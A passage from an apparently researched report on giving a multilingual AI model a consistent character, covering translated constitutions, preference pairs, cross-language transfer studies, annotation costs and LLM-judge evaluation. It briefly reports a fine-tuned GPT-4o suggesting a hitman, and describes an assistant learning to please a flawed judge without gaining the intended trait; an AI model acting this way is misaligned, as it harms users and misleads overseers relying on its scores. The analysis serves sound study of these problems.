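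A developer could avoid this by having the teacher write both replies, one with the constitution and one without, so that they differ mainly in character. But the rejected replies would no longer be the student's own, so the training would target the student's existing habits less directly. A mixture of both kinds of pair seems sensible when the two models differ a lot in fluency.

Introspection depends even more on the student's fluency, because the student writes all the training data itself. If it writes 10,000 self-descriptions in Hindi, it is then trained on any mistakes they contain. English-only introspection avoids that problem but relies on transfer from English to deepen the character in Hindi.

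If a developer divided the 50 prompts for each statement evenly among ten languages, each language would have five to teach a trait such as teasing. That might be enough if character behaved like instruction following, where about 40 non-English examples spread over 11 languages helped considerably. Translating all 50 prompts into every language would be safer, and models can do the translating as long as someone checks that the situations still make sense.

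### Teaching an assistant to tease in German

The statement about gentle teasing shows how these choices play out. A word-for-word German version would be *Ich habe keine Angst davor, sanft zu necken*. The grammar is fine, but *necken* suggests children in a playground or a couple flirting, and few people would want either from an assistant. A German speaker who understood the purpose might write this instead:

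*Ich nehme Leute auch mal auf den Arm, aber nur so, dass sie mitlachen können.*

In English, that is roughly "I sometimes pull people's legs, but only in a way that lets them laugh along." The rewrite fixes the connotation and lets annotators check "respectful" by asking whether the person being teased could laugh too.

The German constitution should also specify whether the assistant says *du* or *Sie*. With *Sie*, the humor has to be drier, or it sounds disrespectful in the way the statement rules out.

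Next, a German speaker could write prompts about five everyday situations that invite a joke, such as a third dead houseplant or a tax return that has waited since spring. The set should also include requests where a joke would hurt, such as help with a letter of condolence. For those requests, the rejected reply in each pair should contain a misplaced joke. If neither reply contains one, the assistant can't learn from the pair when to hold back.

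Suppose one of the prompts is the plan to deliver lunches by subscription, this time from a German user who writes formally. A good pair might look like this:

| | German reply | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 400 Abonnenten ganz ohne Werbung? Dann sollten Ihre Kunden hellsehen können. Bis 400 Leute bestellen, sind Ihre Ersparnisse vermutlich aufgebraucht. | 400 subscribers with no advertising at all? Then your customers had better be clairvoyant. By the time 400 people order, your savings will probably be gone. |
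| Rejected | Ihr Plan sieht kein Geld für Werbung vor. Bis 400 Leute bestellen, sind Ihre Ersparnisse vermutlich aufgebraucht. | Your plan sets aside no money for advertising. By the time 400 people order, your savings will probably be gone. |

Both replies give the same warning in the same words, so the pair teaches only teasing. The pipeline won't produce such closely matched pairs on its own. The teacher might end on the joke and leave out the warning, and DPO would then teach the assistant to joke instead of warning people. Or the teacher could mention the savings when the student never does, and the pair would also teach candor as a side effect. A developer who trains in several languages should check how often each case occurs in each language. If the German teacher leaves out the warning in a tenth of its replies and the English one never does, the training will make the assistant's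 character differ between the two languages while appearing to apply the same constitution.

The joke has to work in German too. The line about clairvoyant customers does, because its humor depends on the situation and not on an English set phrase.

The form of address becomes an issue again in German introspection. When two copies of the same assistant talk to each other, they will probably settle on *du*, as two colleagues of the same age would. The model would then be trained on 2,000 German conversations in which it says *du* to whoever is in the user's role, and it might start saying *du* to customers. Maiya and colleagues keep an instruction in these examples that tells the model it is talking to a copy of itself, which should help it distinguish these conversations from those with customers. A developer could also tell both copies to use *Sie*, though some of the conversations would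 then be rather stiff.

After these steps, the German assistant may still tease less often than the English one. This difference in manner is a failure only if users come away with a more optimistic view of their savings in one language than in the other.

### Traits that carry over and traits that don't

All this work would be unnecessary if English character training carried over to other languages by itself. The evidence on whether it does is limited and comes from experiments that differ a good deal from one another.

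Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, moved a trait from one model to another without further training. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 dialogues that display a trait such as high extraversion. They then subtracted the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and called the difference a personality vector. Adding this vector to a model should add the trait. In the original Llama, scaling the vector up or down moved the agreeableness score between 1.1 and 4.9 on a five-point scale.

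For Korean, they took a publicly available version of the same Llama with extra Korean training, and combined the weights like this:

merged model = Llama + 0.6 × (Korean model − Llama) + 1.4 × (extraverted model − Llama)

Sun and colleagues then gave the merged model a Korean version of a standard personality questionnaire as an interview, and had a GPT model score the answers. They conclude that personality vectors carry over to models adapted for other purposes, including the Korean one.

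The formula is more informative than the conclusion for a developer of a multilingual assistant, because the merge uses the personality change at 140% of its original strength and the Korean adaptation at only 60%. A trait that has to be amplified to show up in Korean might be much weaker there after ordinary English training. The traits were also deliberately strong. A model trained to be as extraverted as possible can lose some of the effect between languages and still be extraverted, whereas a real assistant is usually meant to have a trait only to a certain degree.

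An experiment with a Socratic character, which answers people's statements with probing questions, had less clear-cut results. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (Malíčková, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,458 conversations and then, with DPO, on 440 preference pairs. When someone promises to start exercising on Monday, the trained assistant answers "How many days?" Malíčková tested it with ten prompts in each of seven languages and counted the replies that ended in a question mark. The untrained model's replies almost never did.

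| Language | Replies ending in a question mark | Average words per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 60% | 4.1 |
| English | 30% | 4.8 |
| French | 20% | 5.3 |
| Italian | 10% | 5.1 |
| Slovak | 0% | 3.2 |
| German | 0% | 5.6 |
| Portuguese | 0% | 5.8 |

The table lists Slovak as the source language of the training, yet Slovak comes last. Malíčková attributes the differences to how distant the languages are and how the model splits their words into tokens. That doesn't fit the results for Spanish and Portuguese, which are closely related but stand at opposite ends. Chance must account for some of the differences, since a model that asks questions in 20% of its replies would still ask none in ten replies about one time in nine.

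The results also depend on how questions are counted. A second test credited the assistant for asking a question at any point in a longer exchange, and German rose to almost 48%, while Slovak reached only 6.9%. The paper also describes the training data inconsistently, naming Slovak as the source in one place and calling the corpus multilingual in another. If the corpus contained Spanish conversations, the Spanish result isn't transfer.

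The trained model's replies averaged fewer than six words in all seven languages, against more than 18 for the untrained model. Brevity seems to have carried over much more reliably than questioning. Anyone who checks transfer by reading a few replies could easily miss that the German assistant had stopped asking questions, because it would still sound as terse as the Spanish one.

The question-mark count also rewards undesirable replies. A user who says they feel like a burden to everyone gets the answer "Who and what?", which counts as a success. Malíčková cautions that these short questions could seem hostile to someone vulnerable.

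### Losing a trait in every language at once

The most substantial evidence of transfer concerns the loss of a trained trait. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had received extra training on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then gave it ordinary instruction tuning on 5,000 English examples. One version was trained on general requests and answers, which they call helpfulness data, and another on programming tasks. An LLM judge scored how much consideration each model gave to animals, for instance when a farmer asks about culling wild horses.

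| Test questions | Before instruction tuning | After programming data | After helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in English | 60.2% | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| 84 in other languages | 38.6% | 48.6% | 22.9% |

The helpfulness data was entirely in English, but compassion fell in the other languages too. Compassion was lower outside English to begin with, and in both rows it fell by about 41% of its starting score.

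The score changed more in some individual languages. It dropped from 61.9% to 18.7% in Portuguese and from 60.0% to 17.8% in Vietnamese. But each language had at most ten questions, so these figures are weak evidence about Portuguese or Vietnamese in particular. The total over all 84 questions is much more reliable.

Even that total probably mixes a change in values with a general decline in the quality of answers. The score on the benchmark's control questions fell from 56% to 22% after helpfulness training, which suggests that the answers got worse overall. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the helpfulness dataset contains many poor answers. In a related test, the same model replied in Hindi to only 23% of Hindi prompts. If it did the same here, some of the results for other languages are based on English replies and would therefore resemble the English results.

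The paper also argues that the effect on compassion crosses languages while a similar effect on general moral reasoning stays in English, and concludes that the earlier training had embedded compassion more deeply. This contrast looks less secure, because the effect on moral reasoning nearly disappeared in English in a second run, so the results can't show much about whether it reaches Hindi. On the English part of the moral reasoning test, the model trained on programming led the other by 25.5 points in the first run but by only 2.8 points in the second, which included Malay and Hindi. Both runs used 67 English scenarios.

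The loss still matters when a developer decides the order of training stages. Suppose a company trains its assistant to be candid in ten languages, then does another round of English instruction tuning with no examples of users asking for an opinion on a business plan. The assistant could become less candid in Hindi even though the new data contained no Hindi. It would be safer to do character training after the general stages, or to include examples of the intended traits in all ten languages in any later training.

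Training on a narrow subject can also change a model's character on unrelated subjects. Maiya and colleagues mention earlier research in which GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband. In the compassion experiment, training on everyday English questions changed the model's answers about the treatment of animals in Hebrew and Vietnamese. A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual assistant for one narrow purpose in English therefore has reason to recheck its character in the other languages, including on subjects the new data doesn't cover.

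### The Apertus charter

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the development of Apertus, a family of open models. The first version, released in September 2025, was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. The project also publishes a charter of principles meant to guide the models' behavior. Few other openly documented assistants have both such broad language coverage and a written character.

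Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, describe how they aligned the new version, Apertus 1.5, which comes in two sizes with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Preference training comes first, on about 245,000 prompts that include some multilingual chat. For the smaller model, a judge picked the better of several fresh replies purely by how helpful they were. A short stage devoted to the charter follows:

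1. The model answers a prompt.
2. A judge, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6, reads the answer together with the charter and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely.
3. The model goes over its own answer again with this advice added to the prompt, and recalculates how likely each word is. If the advice was to state a risk more plainly, reassuring phrases become less likely.
4. Training moves the model towards these new probabilities when it sees the prompt alone.

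For this stage, the researchers used 8,354 prompts on safety topics where values shape the answer. The dataset's name includes the label "en", for English. They tried other collections, including PRISM, but the safety prompts worked best, and adding more data brought no measurable benefit. Although the model has an unusually broad knowledge of languages, the final stage of its character training used English prompts, so how it applies the charter in Romansh or Hindi depends on transfer and on the earlier stages.

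In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the smaller model's charter alignment score rose by 22.5 points during preference training, before the charter stage had begun. Training for helpfulness strengthened the intended character in that experiment, but it weakened compassion for animals in the one by Seawell and colleagues. The two results are compatible if the charter mostly describes traits that a judge already rates as helpful, such as honesty and care. Training for helpfulness does not reinforce a trait that most people wouldn't consider part of a helpful answer. Willingness to bluntly criticize a user's cherished business plan may well be closer to that kind of trait.

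The researchers measured a win rate of 67.4% for the charter stage. When the model instead of the Qwen judge wrote the advice on the model's answers, the win rate rose to 73.2%, but mathematics performance fell by about 3%, so they kept the judge. A single win rate doesn't measure whether the assistant follows the charter as closely in Romansh as in English.

The larger Apertus 1.5 model was released without the charter stage because early attempts at it made the model worse at mathematics. After the release, the team traced the problem to mismatched tokenizer settings. With those corrected, the stage raised charter alignment by only 2.4% and lowered chat performance by 1.2%. Users of the two model sizes therefore get assistants with different training on the same charter, whatever language they use.

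This method has a practical advantage over Open Character Training in other languages. For Romansh, it needs only Romansh prompts and a judge that can read the answers, rather than a teacher that can reply in character in Romansh. But like online training, it can't reinforce a warning that the model never writes in Romansh, although the advice could at least make empty praise less likely.

The first version of Apertus tended to mix up the six distinct varieties of Romansh, so the team added a modest amount of translation data, 5,000 examples for each variety. The charter stage would also be easy to extend to more languages, since it took only two hours on 128 processors. A developer could run it once with the English prompts and once with the same prompts divided among English, German, French, Italian and Romansh, then compare how the two models behave in each language. None of these projects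 has yet trained an assistant on one constitution in several languages and made that comparison.

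## What it costs to cover many languages

Giving an assistant the same character in 20 languages takes four kinds of work. Speakers of each language write prompts and rank replies, editors correct machine translations, computers generate text and train the model, and speakers check the results. The human work costs far more than the computing at the data sizes used in published character training.

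### Paying people

Guo and colleagues paid the native speakers who worked on CARE $18 an hour. If a speaker ranks ten pairs of replies an hour, 500 pairs in one language take 50 hours and cost $900, so 20 languages cost $18,000. With 10,000 pairs per language, 20 languages cost $360,000. Having three people rank every pair triples these totals to $54,000 and $1.08 million.

The speed of ten pairs an hour is an assumption, and it affects the cost as much as the wage does. Raters who have to say what each reply would lead a reader to believe may manage only five. A developer can collect more comparisons per hour by showing raters several replies to the same question. With nine replies per question, as in CARE, a rater can compare up to 36 pairs after reading the question once.

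CARE's rate of $18 an hour may also be too low for professional annotators, since some of its contributors were international students, and it doesn't include recruiting, training or managing anyone. These costs can be harder to see when volunteers do the work. If each of the 138,844 pairs that Aya's volunteers wrote from scratch took 15 minutes, they gave almost 35,000 hours, worth about $625,000 at CARE's rate.

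### Paying for tokens

The cost of running a model depends largely on how many tokens it reads and writes. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks words into more pieces in languages that were scarce in the text used to build it. AlgeriaTech News' *AI for the Rest of the World* estimates that an Arabic or Hindi word takes roughly three to five tokens with an English-centered tokenizer, and one or two with a tokenizer designed for many languages. A model that can take in 8,192 tokens at a time has room for about 2,000 words of Hindi at four tokens per word, and almost 5,500 at 1.5 tokens per word. The extra tokens make training data more expensive for the developer to generate, and they give users slower replies and shorter conversations.

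A developer can reduce this cost by building a better tokenizer, preferably before pretraining. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, describe how Cohere did this for a small model that covers 70 languages. They set each language's share of the text used to build the tokenizer with this formula:

share = (d × b) / (sum of d × b over all languages)

Here d is the language's weight in the training data, and b is a weight for its group, the languages that share its family and script. Suppose one language has 90% of the data and a group weight of 0.25, and another has 10% and a group weight of 0.75. The products are 0.225 and 0.075, so the smaller language's share rises from 10% to 25%. Salamanca and colleagues compared the resulting tokenizer with those of three other small models. In most scripts it needed the fewest tokens per character, or close to the fewest, and it did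 particularly well in Khmer, Telugu, Gujarati and Ge'ez, the script of Amharic.

### A budget for one character

The budget below follows the recipe of *Open Character Training*, which uses roughly 500 prompts per character, 50 of them handwritten. The model also writes 12,000 texts, which the budget multiplies to 240,000 to cover 20 languages. The wage comes from CARE. The computing time comes from Tiny Aya, whose post-training runs each took at most 24 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or 384 processor-hours. Every other number is an assumption, and the budget treats English like the other 19 languages.

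| Item | Assumptions for each language | Cost for 20 languages | Repeat for a new model? | Repeat for a revised constitution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the constitution | 20 hours | $7,200 | No | Changed statements |
| Writing 50 prompts | 5 an hour | $3,600 | No | Changed statements |
| Correcting 450 translated prompts | 30 an hour | $5,400 | No | Changed statements |
| Generating 12,000 texts | 2,000 tokens each, $10 per million tokens | $4,800 | Yes | Yes |
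| Checking 200 of those texts | 20 an hour | $3,600 | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking 500 pairs | 10 an hour, three raters | $54,000 | Partly | Changed traits |
| Training the model | One run for all languages, $3 per processor-hour | $1,152 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **$79,752** | | |

Paying people accounts for about 93% of the total. The figure of 2,000 tokens per text assumes 1,000 tokens in English and an average of twice that across the 20 languages. If the average were four times the English figure, generation would cost $9,600, still far less than ranking. Training costs depend more on the model. Tiny Aya has 3.35 billion parameters. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same data would take roughly 21 times as much computing and cost about $24,000.

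Under this plan, speakers check only one text in 60. Reading all 240,000 would cost $216,000, so most of the texts that teach the model its character in Hindi or Korean would be used in training before any person had read them.

A new model with the same constitution needs new texts, new checks and a new training run, which together cost $9,552. The old preference pairs still work for DPO, but their replies show the faults of older models. Ranking 100 new pairs per language would add $10,800 and bring the total to about a quarter of the original budget.

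Revising one of ten statements in the constitution would cost about $16,600. The model would have to write all the self-written texts again because they describe the whole character, but only about a tenth of the prompts and rankings would need replacing. The developer can make this saving only if it has recorded which statement each prompt and pair belongs to.

### What money can't buy

Some languages have too few available raters at any realistic wage. The plan needs three people to rank pairs for 50 hours each, but the Aya Dataset, a volunteer project, had only one contributor in Zulu and one in Sindhi. A developer could search harder, but would also need raters who understand the instructions and can judge an assistant's tone.

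A language may also lack a fluent teacher model. For part of Tiny Aya's training data, Salamanca and colleagues had three models answer each request in the target language. One of them, Cohere's Command A, then compared the three answers and combined their strongest parts. This works well when the models have different weaknesses, but it helps little if none of them writes good Wolof. Command A supports only 23 languages. The method also risks making the assistant's character inconsistent, because a combined answer could take its warmth from one model and its caution from another.

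A teacher model's terms of use may rule it out even if it is fluent. Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues (2024) note in *Aya 23* that Cohere's terms prohibit training on text its models generate. Their project received an exception, but a competitor could hardly expect one.

The remaining limit is the model's capacity. All the languages a model covers share its parameters, so adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at each one. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Cohere has dealt with this problem in its Aya models.

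### From 101 languages to 23, then 70

*Aya Model* introduced the first of these models, Aya 101, in February 2024. It had 13 billion parameters and covered 101 languages. Its successor, Aya 23, came three months later and covered only 23. Aryabumi and colleagues reduced the number of languages partly to give each one more capacity and partly to start from a better pretrained model. Aya 101 was built on mT5, which was out of date but was one of the few pretrained models that covered 101 languages. Cohere's newer Command models were stronger, but their pretraining data included only 23 languages. The team kept to those 23 because it is hard to teach a model a new language after pretraining.

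The smaller Aya 23 model, with 8 billion parameters, won 82.4% of comparisons with Aya 101 across ten languages and lost 14.3%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The result doesn't show how much the narrower coverage helped, because Aya 23 also used a different pretrained model.

Narrowing the coverage to 23 languages also left out about half of the world's population, and excluded languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Only 55,000 of the Aya Dataset's 204,000 examples were in those 23 languages, so almost three-quarters of the volunteers' work went unused in the new model. Aryabumi and colleagues also paid professionals to compare answers in only five languages. Projects often cut this kind of checking first to save money, although it matters most for character.

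Tiny Aya widened the coverage again in 2026, this time with all 70 languages in the pretraining data. Pretraining took 6 trillion tokens and 256 H100s, which few developers of a multilingual assistant could afford just to add languages. The table compares Tiny Aya with two models of similar size. Each cell gives the average score, with the standard deviation across languages in parentheses.

| Model | Everyday requests, 66 languages | Harder requests, 66 languages | Math, 35 languages | Math, African languages only |
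|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 86.9 (6.2) | 67.4 (6.1) | 52.8 (11.7) | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.6 (24.9) | 65.8 (23.2) | 55.4 (26.5) | 17.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67.3 (30.2) | 70.1 (28.5) | 60.9 (33.6) | 6.3 |

Tiny Aya performs much more evenly across languages and is more than twice as accurate as Gemma at math in African languages, but its overall math average is lower than either competitor's. Qwen 3.5 4B, which came out a few weeks later, scored higher than Tiny Aya on the harder requests (76.7) and math (62.5), but not on everyday requests (81.1). Its scores still varied more between languages. Balanced data can make a small model's abilities more even across languages, but it doesn't remove the limit on what the model can do.

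An independent test is less favorable. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six model families on pairs of sentences in 101 languages, where one sentence in each pair has a grammatical error. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Tiny Aya Global scored 93.2% in the seven languages with the most text online and 61.8% in the 36 with the least. Chen and Jumelet conclude that it remains heavily skewed towards well-resourced languages despite Cohere's claims. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those 36 include languages that Tiny Aya was never meant to cover, such as Gothic. But it also scored only 71.2% in the group with the next least text, which includes Welsh and Gujarati, both of which it covers.

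Chen and Jumelet also found that post-training made models worse at grammar. Averaged over the largest model in each family, accuracy fell by 2.8 points in the languages with the least text and 3.3 points in those with the most. The languages with the least text started only 15.3 points above guessing, so they lost 18% of that margin, compared with 7% for those with the most. Some of the drop may come from the test format, because the post-trained models received the sentences inside a chat template and the others received plain text. But character training is also post-training, so a developer who adds it in a low-resource language should check that the assistant still writes the language correctly.

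Salamanca and colleagues kept Tiny Aya's preference training short for a similar reason, to avoid making the model forget other skills. That stage taught it its name, its list of languages and safe behavior. They also trained regional versions, but this could weaken instruction following and safety, so they merged each version with the global model. Regional training might also weaken a fuller character, and nobody has tested whether merging would restore it.

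### What to pay for first

The constitution and prompts should come first. In all 20 languages they cost $16,200, and they remain useful when the model changes.

Next, the developer should buy a small native sample in every language the model already handles well. Guo and colleagues report that training on a quarter of CARE produced a 74% improvement, and the rest brought further gains. A quarter of the Arabic training questions is only about 160. They also found that models with more cultural knowledge gained more from the training, so rankings are a poor first purchase for a language the model barely knows. A trait such as candor could need a quite different amount of data from cultural knowledge.

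That uncertainty is a reason to spend in steps. Having three raters rank 100 pairs in each of the 20 languages costs $10,800. If the first results reveal a problem in eight languages, ranking 400 more pairs in each would cost $17,280, bringing the total to about $28,000, roughly half the price of ranking 500 pairs in every language. Paying $1.08 million for 10,000 pairs per language makes little sense until someone shows that keeping character consistent takes that much data.

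A developer that can't afford to cover every language has to choose some and rely on transfer to the others. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar choice for training that makes a model forget particular facts. Training in every language did more damage to the model's other knowledge and multilingual writing than training in only some. The languages that worked best individually didn't necessarily make the best set, perhaps because training in two of them can transfer to the same related languages.

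Their method therefore chooses languages as a group. It measures how closely the model's internal representation of a text matches that of its translation, then looks for a set that includes a close match for every language left out. The model retained 8% to 27% less in the untrained languages than it did when every language had an equal chance of selection. The method needs no raters, so a developer could cheaply try it for character, but making a model forget a fact is very different from training it to be candid. More languages may not require more prompts, since Dang and colleagues improved a model in 23 languages by dividing a fixed number of prompts among them.

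If an editor can correct five translated pairs an hour, 100 translated pairs cost $360 per language, only a third less than the $540 for having three speakers rank 100 pairs. The better reason to translate is that some judgments, such as whether to give the warning about the savings, should be the same in every language, so an editor only has to make sure the translation is clear. Pairs about politeness or humor still need native raters. In a language such as Zulu, a developer may find one editor but not three raters. It could still use translated pairs to teach the assistant to give the warning, and rely on its manner transferring from other languages.

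## Testing whether the gap has closed

A developer that has trained its assistant on Hindi examples needs to know whether the assistant's character in Hindi is now closer to its character in English, and whether the Hindi examples caused the change. Comparing replies from before and after the training establishes only the first, because any further training might have had the same effect.

### Setting up the comparison

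The test needs requests that call for the trait, such as asking for feedback on the plan to deliver lunches by subscription. It could run like this:

1. Collect the requests, have speakers put each one into every language, and keep them all out of the training data.
2. Record the starting model's replies.
3. Train one copy of the model on the remedy, for example 4,000 examples divided between English and Hindi.
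4. Train a second copy, the control, on 4,000 English examples of the same kind.
5. Give both trained copies the same requests, with the same settings.
6. Score all the replies together with one measure, without telling the judge which model wrote them.

The control matters because candid examples in English may also make the assistant more candid in Hindi. If the gap shrinks as much in the control, the developer didn't need the Hindi data. The two training sets should contain equal numbers of examples, not tokens, since the same example takes more tokens in Hindi.

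Developers should leave at least one language, say Arabic, out of both training sets to test whether the remedy also works in languages they can't cover.

### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose that, on a scale from rigor to warmth, Hindi replies average 0.40 standard deviations warmer than English ones before training and 0.20 warmer afterwards. If scores follow a bell curve, a random Hindi reply is warmer than a random English one about 61 times in 100 before training and 56 afterwards.

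The developer can see that change only if chance doesn't swamp it. The standard error measures how far a result typically lies from the true value by chance. For a gap between two languages with n conversations each, it is

standard error of the gap = √(1/n + 1/n)

The reduction in the gap is the difference between two measurements, one before training and one after, so its standard error is √2 times that of either measurement.

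| Conversations per language | Standard error of each gap | Standard error of the fall | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.20 | −0.19 to 0.59 |

With 5,000 conversations, about as many as Anthropic sampled for each model and language, the fall is unmistakable. With 100, a fall at least this large would occur about one time in six even if the training had no effect. A developer would need about 800 conversations per language in each round for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

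These figures treat every conversation as independent. Using the same requests in both languages makes the estimate of the gap more precise, because some requests get warm replies in any language and that shared variation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If scores for the same request have a correlation of 0.5 between languages, the standard error of a gap with 100 requests falls from 0.14 to 0.10. But sending 50 requests 100 times each provides less evidence than sending 5,000 different requests.

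With 5,000 conversations per language, the full test might produce these gaps:

| Model | Hindi and English | Arabic and English |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Control, English data only | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Remedy, English and Hindi data | 0.20 | 0.28 |

English data alone narrows the Hindi gap by 0.06, so the Hindi examples account for 0.14 of the 0.20 fall. In Arabic, the remedy beats the control by only 0.03, about one standard error, which is too little to show that the Hindi examples helped.

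The standard errors don't account for differences between training runs. In the experiment by Seawell and colleagues, one effect nearly disappeared in a second run, so the developer should train each copy more than once if it can.

A small test can also make a gap seem to disappear. If the true gap is still 0.20, a test with 100 conversations per language will find no statistically significant gap about 70% of the time. To claim that the gap has closed, a developer should set a limit, the largest gap it would accept, and show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below that limit. With a limit of 0.10 and 5,000 conversations per language, the measured gap would have to be about 0.06 or less.

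### When a smaller gap isn't an improvement

The gap is a difference between two positions, so it can halve without any improvement in Hindi. In the next table, whose numbers are also invented, negative positions indicate rigorous replies and positive ones indicate warm replies. The last two columns show how many replies warn the user that the savings will run out.

| Outcome | English position | Hindi position | Gap | English replies that warn | Hindi replies that warn |
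|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.15 | +0.25 | 0.40 | 90% | 60% |
| Hindi becomes more rigorous | −0.15 | +0.05 | 0.20 | 90% | 76% |
| English becomes warmer | +0.05 | +0.25 | 0.20 | 74% | 60% |
| Character weakens in both | −0.08 | +0.12 | 0.20 | 70% | 50% |

Only the first of these changes helps Hindi speakers. If the assistant becomes warmer in English, English speakers lose warnings and Hindi speakers gain nothing. If the character weakens everywhere, the assistant gives less encouragement and fewer warnings in both languages. The scale measures only the balance between warmth and rigor, so the assistant appears to have become more rigorous in Hindi even though fewer Hindi speakers get the warning. The developer therefore has to measure adherence to the constitution as well as consistency between languages.

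The developer should use the mean and standard deviation from before training to score replies from both before and after it. Anthropic gives each model's position relative to the mean of all the conversations in its sample. If a developer recalculated that mean after training, a shift that affected every language equally would not show up in the results. Recalculating the standard deviation can also make a gap look smaller. If replies varied twice as widely after training, an unchanged gap of 0.40 would appear as 0.20.

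### How well judges work outside English

People can't score tens of thousands of replies in 20 languages, so LLM judges and reward models do most of the scoring. In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested 25 of these models in 23 languages. They took an English test in which each prompt has a better and a worse response, translated it with Google Translate, and had people check the translations. A model passes if it picks the better response.

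On average, LLM judges did 3% worse in other languages than in English. Conventional reward models, and models that use the probabilities from DPO as scores, did more than 8% worse, with the largest drops exceeding 13%. The difference was especially clear in ordinary chat, where an assistant's manner matters most. Among the ten best models, the LLM judges lost less than three points in chat, while the other three models lost between 10 and 21.

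Some of the drop came from the translations. Scores were 1–3% higher with Google Translate than with NLLB, an open translation model that is generally less accurate. A developer who tests with rough translations will therefore underestimate how well judges perform.

The labels marking which response was better came from the English test. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish initially agreed with 80% to 87% of the labels they checked. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after Gureja and colleagues refined the data and discussed disagreements with the annotators, so the higher figures aren't an independent check. In most disagreements, an annotator had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers could resolve these cases because the test was about safety, but they would have had no similar basis for telling a Hindi speaker how warm an adviser should be.

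Newer judges have a smaller gap in accuracy. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 3 models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages to follow a scoring rubric, write out their reasoning and then give a verdict. The table compares accuracy on M-RewardBench with accuracy on the original English test.

| Judge | 23 languages, before → after | English, before → after | English lead, before → after |
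|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 84.51% → 87.61% | 88.04% → 89.74% | 3.53 → 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 86.57% → 88.44% | 88.77% → 90.50% | 2.20 → 2.06 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 88.46% → 89.18% | 89.72% → 90.79% | 1.26 → 1.61 |

Every judge improved, but the gap clearly narrowed only for the smallest. The largest had a small gap before this training, so most of the progress since 2024 seems to come from better base models. English rubrics and English reasoning still worked best, even for judging replies in other languages.

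A judge's accuracy on translated tests is weak evidence that it can predict what speakers themselves prefer. On IndoPref, which records the choices of Indonesian speakers, the accuracy of the largest of these judges rose only from 73.2% before training to 74.1% after.

A judge can also be accurate on average but rate the same content differently in different languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models judge the same correct answers in different languages (25 in total). Chance-corrected agreement between a model's verdicts in different languages averaged only about 0.3.

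That figure makes the judges look less consistent than they were. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers but scored only 0.14 for consistency. Those numbers imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. The score is low because it discounts matches expected by chance, which are common when nearly all verdicts are "correct". The models were more consistent when they answered yes or no than when they gave a grade from 1 to 5, so a developer would do better to ask whether a reply warns about the savings than to ask for a candor rating.

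If a judge mistakes ordinary Hindi courtesy for warmth, the measured gap will be too large. Suppose this error adds 0.10 both before and after training, and the measured gap falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The true gap fell from 0.30 to 0.10, so the measured fall of 0.20 is still correct. The developer can estimate this bias by having speakers prepare pairs of Hindi and English replies that they consider equally warm, then checking whether the judge scores them equally.

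Researchers often don't check LLM judges against human ratings or reference labels in languages other than English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual settings or for low-resource languages. In 23 of them, the researchers made this comparison in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. One team built a judge for conversations in five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English, where its reliability was least in doubt.

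### When the same judge trains and tests

Suppose a judge treats the respectful Hindi particle *ji* as a sign of warmth. A developer uses this judge as a reward model to make the Hindi assistant more rigorous, and the assistant learns to leave out *ji*. The same judge then scores the gap as closed, even though the assistant still doesn't warn people about their savings and has become less polite.

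Testing the assistant with the same judge used in training is circular, because training teaches the assistant to score well with that judge, even where the judge is wrong. A high score shows that the optimization worked, but not that the assistant has the intended character.

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, tested how much of such an improvement people can see. They first built a dataset of 6,423 pairs of replies in 47 language varieties, including several kinds of Spanish and English. At least three native speakers rated each pair from 1 to 5 on one of four dimensions:

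| Dimension | What raters judge | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Clear, coherent and grammatical language | What would you change about your country's education system? |
| Tone | A helpful, insightful, engaging and fair voice | The user has felt stuck for weeks |
| Localized tone | Local expressions and cultural sensitivity | How do you politely ask for a second helping at a family gathering? |
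| Localized factuality | Accurate and complete local information | How would you help a host family prepare for a holiday? |

The two dimensions of tone come closer to measuring character than most preference data does. But they measure whether a tone is good, not whether it is the one the developer intended, so a warm reply and a rigorous reply could both get a 5.

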